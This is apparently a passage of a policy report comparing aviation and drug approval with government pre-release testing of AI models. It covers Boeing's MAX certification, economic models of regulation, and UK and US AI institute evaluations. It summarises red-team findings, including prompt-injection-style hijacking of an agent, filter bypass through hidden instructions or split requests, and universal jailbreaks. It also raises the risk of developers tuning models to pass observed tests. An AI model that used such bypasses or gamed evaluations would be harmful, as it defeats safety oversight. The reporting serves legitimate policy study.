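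The MAX 7 is a closer test of whether the power to refuse changed a product. Boeing had discovered that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat the front of the engine casing if pilots left it on too long in dry air. Parts of the casing could then break off and hit the aircraft. In August 2023 the FAA told pilots of the MAX versions already in service to limit their use of the system. Boeing then asked for an exemption until May 2026, so that the MAX 7 could enter service with the same flaw and the same instructions while Boeing designed a repair.

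On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged the FAA to reject Boeing's exemption request, and Boeing withdrew it on 29 January. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 after requiring Boeing to redesign the anti-ice system, update the flight-control software and improve the cockpit alerts, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

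Public anger over the panel probably explains why Boeing withdrew the request when it did. But that anger could affect the MAX 7 only because Boeing still needed the FAA's permission to sell it. The MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already certified, had the same flaw and kept flying with a warning to pilots. This difference is good evidence that requiring approval before sale can force a design change that a regulator would not otherwise insist on immediately.

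| Aircraft | First planned delivery | FAA certification | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 7 | 2019 | 3 August 2026 | Approved |
| 737 MAX 10 | 2020 | 20 October 2026 | Approved, with deliveries expected in 2027 |
| 777X | 2020 | None | Still in certification |

The MAX 10 is the first airliner to be certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, as amended, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for it. Shortly before the approval, the FAA investigated a software fault that affected automated navigation when pilots abandoned a landing, and let the process continue only after deciding that the fault was not a safety concern. In 2022, Congress had required improvements with deadlines that run from the MAX 10's approval. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing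 MAX aircraft by October 2029.

The 777X has still not been certified. In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced a further delay because the aircraft's engines had not yet been approved, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, on the German site airliners.de. GE Aerospace, which makes the engines, had found that one of their seals wore out too quickly but was confident that this would not prevent the 777X from entering service in 2027, KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported. On 27 October Ortberg said that the FAA had not yet authorised Boeing to complete the certification flights, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026). A month later, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicted another delay. Boeing has appointed an executive, Doug Ackerman, to review how it handles certification,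 according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

### The price of a firmer regulator

These delays have been expensive for Boeing, which recorded a $4.9 billion charge in October 2025 when it postponed the first 777X delivery to 2027. Airlines also went without aircraft they had planned their routes around. Ryan reports that Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of its outstanding MAX orders. Slotnick (2026), in *FAA certifies smallest Boeing 737 MAX after years of delays*, puts the MAX 7's delay at more than four years.

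The FAA did not cause all of the delay. The pandemic slowed Boeing's work, the engine-seal problem was GE's, and the anti-ice flaw was in Boeing's design. Some of the time went into repairs the aircraft needed anyway, and some probably went into paperwork and waiting for officials. No published figure separates the two, so it's hard to say how much of the delay made the aircraft safer.

Critics of strict certification also argue that it keeps older designs in service longer. Southwest, the first customer for the delayed MAX 7, had to keep flying older 737-700s, which burn more fuel. The delay probably did little harm to safety, because the 737-700 has a very good record and doesn't have MCAS. The argument would be stronger if the delayed aircraft were clearly safer than the one it was meant to replace.

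Strict rules for new designs can also do harm by encouraging manufacturers to keep modifying old ones. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to excuse the MAX from parts of the modern rule on crew alerts, which a completely new aircraft would have had to meet. Boeing argued that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, according to the *Seattle Times*. The MAX therefore entered service with larger engines, new software to compensate for them, and an alerting system that fell short of the rule. If a regulator examines new products much more strictly than changes to existing ones, companies have a reason to present a major change as a minor one, as Boeing did with MCAS.

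## 1981 to 2024: what economic models say a power to refuse changes

Boeing redesigned the MAX 7's anti-ice system publicly, but companies usually decide in private what to fix, test or abandon, often years before a regulator rules. Economists have modeled how the prospect of refusal changes those decisions. Their models can show what the effect depends on, but not how large it is.

### One flaw under three rules

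Suppose a developer will earn 100 from releasing a product, and government testers find a flaw that would cost 20 to repair. If the developer releases the product without the repair, it expects to lose 5 through complaints, refunds and lawsuits, though the harm to other people may be much larger. If the testers publish the finding, the developer's expected loss rises to 25.

| Rule | Profit from shipping the flaw | Profit from repairing it | Developer's choice |
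|---|---:|---:|---|
| Advisory testing, unpublished | 95 | 80 | Ship |
| Advisory testing, published | 75 | 80 | Repair |
| Power to refuse | 0 | 80 | Repair |

Here publicity works as well as a power to refuse, and the regulator never has to refuse anything. The two differ when repairs are more expensive. If the repair costs 40, a developer facing publicity earns 75 by shipping and 60 by repairing, so it ships. A developer facing refusal still repairs, because otherwise it earns nothing. In general, an advisory tester gets a repair only if it costs less than the developer expects to lose by shipping the flaw. If the regulator can refuse release, the developer makes any repair that costs less than the release is worth, and drops the product if the repair costs more.

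Now suppose the developer can spend 6 at the design stage to cut the chance of a flaw from 50% to 10%. Under unpublished advisory testing, a flaw costs the developer 5 whether or not the testers find it. Prevention therefore saves an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 6 it costs, however good the tests are.

With a power to refuse, a flaw costs the developer 20 if the test catches it and 5 if the test misses it. If the test catches a flaw with probability *q*, the average cost is 20*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 15*q*. Prevention therefore saves 0.4 × (5 + 15*q*), which is more than 6 only if *q* exceeds two thirds.

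A small improvement in the test can then make a large difference. If the test catches 60% of flaws, the developer doesn't invest in prevention, half its products have the flaw, and 20% ship with it. If the test catches 70%, it does invest, only a tenth of the products have the flaw, and 3% ship with it. Across an industry the change would be more gradual, since companies' costs differ. But if the test is weak, a power to refuse may lead developers only to repair the flaws testers find, not to design more carefully. In this example, published testing would make prevention worthwhile at the same catch rate, because the developer would again repair every flaw the test caught.

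Tests also catch some kinds of flaw more easily than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an overseer who can veto an agency's new regulations but can observe only some of the agency's work on them. The veto can improve the regulations, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. Their model is about government agencies, but an AI developer under review would probably have a similar reason to concentrate on what the examiner can test.

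### Products that companies never submit

Developers often know a lot about their products before any official sees them, and can decide whether to submit them. Carpenter and Ting modelled this decision in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). A company starts with private evidence about its product's quality. It can run up to two trials, whose results are public, and can submit the product or drop it at any stage. Trials and applications both cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and can refuse the application.

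Suppose the private evidence amounts to 4 successes in 10 earlier trials for a better product and 3 in 10 for a worse one. The regulator wants an expected success rate of at least 41%. If the first public trial fails, the regulator will refuse either product unless the second succeeds. A company with the worse product may decide that another trial and an application would cost more than it could hope to gain, and drop the product. If it does, only better products go on to the second trial, and the regulator approves all those that succeed. The regulator refuses no company on this path, even though its standard led companies to drop the worse products.

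The regulator does less well when the first trial succeeds. The better product then has a record of 5 in 11 (45%) and the worse one 4 in 11 (36%), but the regulator sees only the successful trial, which looks the same for both. If better products are scarce and companies apply at this point, worse products make up about half of the applications, so the average application only just meets the 41% standard. The regulator refuses some applications at random to discourage more companies from applying with worse products. Carpenter and Ting write that the regulator can deter applications for the worst products but cannot screen out products just below its standard.

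Their data include 16,723 drugs that had gone beyond laboratory and animal testing and had reliable records. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them, about one in six, for an FDA decision. Some of the others were still in development, and many had probably failed for reasons unrelated to the FDA, so the figure doesn't measure deterrence.

Carpenter and Ting also tested some of the model's less obvious predictions. The model implies that, among drugs that large companies had developed for a long time, more experienced companies should have fewer bad approvals. The data fit this prediction, whether bad approvals were measured by later label changes or by withdrawals in other rich countries. The results for drugs with short development times were mixed. These findings are some evidence that companies choose strategically when to submit, but they do not directly test the power to refuse, because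 the FDA had that power over every drug in the sample.

### Who decides when testing stops

A company that must persuade a reviewer also has to decide how long to keep paying for tests. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for the research and a reviewer who cares about the product's effect on the public. Each result raises or lowers both sides' estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company gives up if the estimate falls too low, and the reviewer approves if it rises high enough.

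Suppose a good product is worth 10 to the public and a bad one costs it 30. A reviewer who had to decide at once would approve if 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) was at least zero, which means a *p* of at least 75%. What happens next depends on who controls the testing:

- If the company can ask for approval only once and the reviewer cannot demand more research, the company stops testing as soon as *p* reaches 75%. Further results could only hurt its case. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the early 1900s, when doctors had to judge drugs on whatever evidence companies offered.
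- If the reviewer can keep asking for more evidence, as under the 1938 Act, it holds out for more than 75%, because the company pays for the extra research. But the company now has further to go, so it gives up sooner after bad results and abandons more good products.
- If the reviewer can commit itself to a standard in advance, it does best to choose one between these two levels. The company then keeps testing for longer after a disappointing result, and both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani link this arrangement to the 1962 amendments.

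A more powerful reviewer therefore approves fewer bad products but also causes companies to abandon more good ones. If research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better when the company controls the testing. This finding doesn't support advisory testing, because even the weakest reviewer in their model can reject a product, whereas an AI developer can release a model at any value of *p*. The calculation counts the company's profits as a benefit to society, so someone who cares only about the public's safety would set a higher standard.

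The model matches drug law fairly loosely. In the model, the change from the 1938 arrangement to the 1962 one lowers the standard for approval, but Congress raised the standard in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs worked. The model fits the FDA's power over human trials better, since it implies that a regulator that considers the cost of research should sometimes stop unpromising work before it starts. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that the FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications on hold in 2013 and later let about half of the held applications go ahead.

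### Why companies might publish bad results

If developers published their own test results, customers could punish them for flaws without government help. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might publish voluntarily. Suppose three products have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30, and buyers know that each developer has a score and cannot fake it. If none publishes, buyers expect the average, 60, from each. The developer with 90 therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 45 from each of the other two, so the developer with 60 publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the last product scored 30.

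This reasoning fails if buyers don't know that a result exists, because a silent developer may not have run the test. It may even avoid testing so that it has nothing to reveal. Buyers must also know how much testing took place, or a developer could run ten tests and publish only the best two. Similarly, Henry and Ottaviani say their model's results would still hold if the company saw the evidence privately and could prove what it disclosed, but only if the reviewer could observe how long the research had lasted. Drug companies' press releases left out most of the criticisms in the FDA's letters, and investors who had not seen the letters could not tell how many criticisms were missing.

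Customers must also care about the flaw. They will probably avoid a product that might injure them, but they have less reason to avoid an AI model that helps someone else attack a hospital's computers. For such harms, publication might barely raise the developer's expected loss above 5. Official publicity can also work in other ways. For example, the NTSB sends its advice to regulators that can make it compulsory.

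### Lawsuits and recalls as substitutes for approval

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, is another way to make a flaw expensive for its developer. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) explains when liability gives companies too little reason to take care. A company's expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance that victims sue, times the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

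Suppose the flaw from the first example has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 in harm. The expected harm is 100, so the developer should spend 20 on the repair. But if its assets are only 150, it expects to pay at most 0.1 × 150 = 15, even if victims are certain to sue. If it could pay in full but victims sued in only 15% of cases, it would also expect to pay 15. In either case, the repair costs more than the developer expects to pay, so it ships the flaw. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if the harm is spread thinly over many people.

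Regulation's weakness in Shavell's model is that the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company's activity is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Relatively safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Combining regulation with liability is often best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and the threat of lawsuits will push the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies are unlikely to be sued or to be able to pay damages, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell adds that liability works even less well for companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands better. His regulator enforces a general standard and does not examine each product, so the model supports rules before release more directly than case-by-case approval.

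Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) adds administrative cost to the comparison. Courts act only after harm, while a reviewer also has to examine safe products. Shavell still concludes that significant hazards to health or the environment usually call for direct regulation.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability with two kinds of regulation. In one, a regulator must approve a product before release and can withdraw it later. In the other, the regulator can only withdraw it. In the model, an unregulated company earns as much from a bad product as from a good one, so it releases the product immediately, without testing it, and never withdraws it. This is an extreme starting point, because real companies have reputations to protect.

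The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all of the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough to get it to test, release and withdraw the product as society would want. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, full liability would make the company test too little and give up too soon. Henry and colleagues therefore favour approval without liability in that case, with standards lenient enough to encourage research. Between these extremes, they recommend combining approval with some liability.

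A power to withdraw products can also give companies a reason to test before launch, even if they need no approval, because a product with weak evidence behind it may not stay on the market for long. Withdrawal may not work for an AI model whose weights are already public, and it can be expensive for other products. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study decisions that are costly to undo, and ask when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen them.

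Henry and colleagues suggest that aviation relies more on liability and less on strict approval than medicine does. They note that the first 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. The MAX also shows the risk of relying on liability, because the prospect of lawsuits did not lead Boeing to correct MCAS before two aircraft had crashed.

### Rivals, ruinous harm, capture and updates

The models of approval include only one company. Carpenter and Ting leave competition to later research, as do Henry and Ottaviani. Suppose that repairing the flaw in the first example also delays the launch, and the developer loses 30 in sales to a rival. The repair now costs 50 in all, so the prospect of losing 25 from bad publicity is no longer enough to make the developer do it. A power to refuse release is still enough, unless the developer can launch in another country instead. If the rival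 has to pass the same review, the developer may lose fewer sales by waiting.

Shavell allows for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but Henry and colleagues assume that a company always pays what it owes. Their case for liability is therefore weaker for a disaster whose damages would be many times what the developer could pay. A power to refuse avoids this problem because a refusal denies the developer the revenue from a release before anyone is hurt.

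The regulators in these models also apply their standards honestly. No official hopes for a job with the company, fears its allies in Congress or depends on its employees for information. In the prevention example, suppose the test catches 90% of flaws but officials give in to the developer on a third of those. The developer then has to repair only 60% of its flaws, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so prevention is no longer worth its cost.

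In the approval models, a product's quality is fixed and testing gradually reveals it. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the MAX's development, and AI developers can update a model after release. If nobody reviews the update, *q* is zero for any flaw it introduces. Preventing such a flaw then saves the developer only 2, the same as under unpublished advisory testing, even if the regulator had full power to refuse the original version.

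## 2023 to 2025: AI models are tested by agreement

Governments began testing frontier models in 2023, but they had no power to reject a model and had to negotiate with developers for access before release.

### How the agreements began

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He persuaded all three to let the government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In public, Sunak described the deal only as "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what that meant.

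Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study how a model works internally as well as how it answers questions. The companies would not consider it, because weights are their most valuable property and other governments might have demanded the same. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

Because the testers' questions would go through the companies' own computers, a company could see them and adjust its model to pass. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions. For example, to learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, they could ask it for equally advanced help with a harmless one.

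In November 2023 Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies endorsed a statement on testing. They agreed that governments should help ensure that outsiders test frontier models, so that companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging their own products. Sunak also turned a government task force into UK AISI, with £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of its new counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI).

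In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden also directed the Commerce Department to require American developers of the largest models to report their training plans and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require them to get government permission before release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to give US AISI access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI. It kept testing both companies' products and signed agreements with more developers in May 2026.

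### One test, from access to release

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for both the version of the model that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks for testers to be able to turn other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. With this access, testers can measure separately what a model can do and how well its safeguards stop people from using those abilities.

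Government testers may have to work with an unfinished product. The version of o1 that the US and UK institutes received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release, and it made errors when it used software tools. The institutes adapted their own software to recover from these errors, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better optimised for using tools might score higher. The model that customers received could therefore have been more capable than the one the institutes tested.

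The institutes had each model only for a limited period. UK AISI plans to begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two devising better prompts and attacks. The most serious cases can take several more weeks, because they require outside experts and sometimes trials that compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. The testers cannot postpone the launch to get this extra time. To save time, UK AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the one due for release.

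Once they had access, staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, fixed the faults they found in their set-up, and ran the full set. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then repeated the full run.

The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on knowledge of biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tested the strength of its safeguards. They tested o1 in the same areas except safeguards. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the older models tested. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read through the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

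UK AISI chose its own 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private. On the easier ones, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next difficulty level, both solved 46%. Someone who saw only the American result might conclude that o1 was the best model yet at hacking, which the British result does not support. With only 40 tasks, each American score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and someone with a bigger budget might have got better results from the model.

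Refusing a release on the basis of such scores would be hard, and the institutes did not suggest doing so. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. The institutes gave the developer measurements without recommending whether to launch or wait.

Anthropic and OpenAI saw initial findings before they released their models. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's launch, and UK AISI withheld its biology results. According to the report, testers could "routinely" get around the model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results mainly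 within government and with AI companies for its first two years.

After the test, US AISI planned to suggest possible safety improvements to the developer. NIST did not announce any requirement that the developer adopt them or explain why it had not. The NTSB's recommendations are also only advice, but the Secretary of Transportation must formally respond to them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic repaired

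In January 2025 TIME wrote that UK AISI had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. On 12 September 2025 the two companies with American agreements each published an account of what they had changed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the product worked, but it found the flaws after the product's release. Its staff first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick that takes control of an AI agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an attacker control the computer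 the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is good evidence that a government tester can find something important that a well-funded developer has missed. Early access probably helped CAISI find the flaws sooner, but otherwise the case is not evidence for the value of review before release. Even a regulator with full power to refuse ChatGPT Agent would have approved it with both flaws, unless it had found them before the launch.

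UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their protections, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations. The two teams met about once a week. When the testers broke a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again.

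The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its monitoring systems further. Some of the flaws would have been much harder for a real attacker to find, because OpenAI had given the testers inside information and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

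This way of working is quite different from the secrecy that Britain negotiated in 2023. Testers have to hide their questions from the developer to get an accurate measurement, but they have to explain how an attack works if they want the developer to fix the flaw. UK AISI does both, and has said that it still needs to agree with companies on how much of its methods to reveal.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers similar work on the filters that screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. Both institutes tested several versions of these filters, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release. They found that people could get past the filters by using hidden instructions or by disguising or breaking up forbidden requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but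 one attack led it to redesign the safeguards because a patch would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic did not say how many flaws there were or how long repairs took.

| Change | When testers found the flaw | Cost of the repair | Delay to a release | Who describes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | After release | Probably low: one business day | None, since the product was already out | OpenAI |
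| OpenAI strengthens safeguards against biological misuse | Before and after releases | Moderate: months of repeated work | None mentioned | OpenAI, which also gives UK AISI's view |
| Anthropic patches its filters | Before and after releases | Probably low for each patch | None mentioned | Anthropic |
| Anthropic redesigns its safeguards | Not stated | Probably the highest of the four | None mentioned | Anthropic |

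The redesign is the best evidence that advisory testing can lead to more than quick patches. But all four changes were to filters, monitoring and product settings around a model. Neither company said that the government testers' findings had led it to abandon a model, retrain one to remove a dangerous ability, or postpone a launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the tests help companies to "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but it gives no example of a decision that changed.

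This fits the economic models, in which advisory testing leads only to the cheaper repairs. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent endangered OpenAI's own customers, so the company had a strong reason to repair them. Biological misuse is a better test of advisory review, because most of the people it could harm are not customers and market pressure is therefore weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic still did substantial work on it, but they had already decided to build such safeguards, and the testers helped improve them. OpenAI had also run three testing campaigns of its own, totaling more than 5,000 hours, and Anthropic pays outsiders to report flaws. The companies might have found some of the same weaknesses without the government.

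The companies' accounts are also hard to check. NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to security improvements, and UK AISI confirmed the same of its own work, but both referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies therefore chose which repairs to describe, much as drug companies chose which of the FDA's criticisms to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been more open than the drug companies, but outsiders cannot compare their posts with the testers' full reports. Both companies also had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described the two as building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies.

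### UK AISI's own figures

UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch: o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini Ultra. Two people familiar with the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. The institute's first published results, which its *Fourth progress report* announced in 2024, came from models that were already public.

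By the end of 2025 the total had passed 30. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", which supports the companies' accounts. Beaumont also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities found in an exercise on AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws were repaired.

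UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a more useful measure, which is the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request. For one leading model, they needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse, using a method that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method. A novice would probably need far longer.

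The comparison covers only two models, which UK AISI did not name and which may come from different companies. It also reflects all the work the developers did to improve their safeguards, and repairs after government tests were only part of that work. UK AISI attributes the progress to new training methods, more monitoring of conversations, and greater efforts by companies to find and close jailbreaks.

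Progress was also uneven. Simple, widely known attacks broke some recent models, and even well-defended models were often much easier to break on forbidden requests unrelated to biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and UK AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. If government testing were enough to make developers invest in safeguards, their safeguards would probably differ less.

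The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. A regulator that refused any model with such a flaw would have had to refuse all of them. A more practical rule might set a minimum time that a model must withstand expert attack, much as the FAA and a manufacturer agree in advance on what counts as passing a test. But someone would have to choose that minimum, and the developer of the weaker model in UK AISI's comparison would have had a strong reason to argue for a low one.

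### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

These repairs all came from companies that had chosen to cooperate closely. In 2025 Google released a leading model without first giving the British testers a chance to examine it, which showed how easily a developer could bypass them.

At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish safety reports on major new models more powerful than any then available (Fortune, 2025). At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to disclose whether governments had taken part in the assessment.

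On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying that the model outperformed its rivals on common tests. On 3 April a senior manager said that Google had published no report because the release was "experimental", and that it had already run safety tests. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short document with a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, in which it said that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them.

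In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to disclose which government bodies tested each model and when (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". UK AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google admitted to TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release, too late for the check to affect the launch.

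Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends partly on which commitment is meant. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes their wording. Companies were to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" governments were involved in assessing their models. A company could therefore keep these promises without showing a model to a government before release, as long as it said so. The criticism that Google disclosed too little, too late is stronger, since it took five months to answer a question about who had tested the model. Google's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the access before release that its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had promised Sunak in 2023, though there was no penalty for breaking either that promise or the Seoul commitments.

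Other companies also interpreted their commitments loosely. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". It released a research tool, Deep Research, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. As of late August, Elon Musk's company xAI had published no report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. These cases show that when a commitment is voluntary, the developer also decides what words like "frontier" and "deployment" mean, though they do not show whether government testers saw the models. A drug company cannot avoid FDA review by calling a nationwide launch experimental. Merrell came close to doing so with thalidomide, and Congress then tightened the rules on trials.

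Despite the dispute, Google and UK AISI had begun a research partnership by the end of 2025, which covers shared data, joint publications and studies of how to keep AI systems under control. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME in January 2025 that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The NTSB can blame a manufacturer for a crash and still investigate that manufacturer's next crash, but UK AISI might not get to test a developer's next model if it publicly accused the developer of breaking a promise.

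## January to June 2026: an order modelled on drug approval is discussed and a voluntary one is signed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. No US law required Anthropic to hold it back. Within a month, White House officials were discussing whether the government should review such models before release, and one of them compared the idea to drug approval.

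### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the programs' developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. UK AISI's tests supported Anthropic's account. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) notes that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours.

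Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos widely.

A developer may therefore hold back a valuable product without a regulator's order. But Anthropic could only delay the spread of Mythos's abilities, because its rivals were close behind. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched those abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to a related security tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but no rule required the next company to do the same.

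### New testing agreements and the drug comparison

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

NIST's announcement gives a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, but does not specify how many took place before a launch. The total therefore does not show how often testers had a chance to influence one. Within days the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) said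 CAISI's staff received no explanation. At the time, officials were arguing over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing.

The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying a possible executive order on future AI models that might create vulnerabilities. Companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought the testing would quite likely extend to all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

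An order that followed drug approval literally would have put the burden of proof on developers and given the government power to refuse a release. The administration had not agreed on either. Some officials wanted to see new models before release but not to block them.

Hassett's colleagues quickly distanced themselves from the comparison. That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. The next day a senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to work with companies rather than regulate them, according to a copy of the story in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new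 bureaucracy to approve AIs".

### Whether the abandoned draft was mandatory

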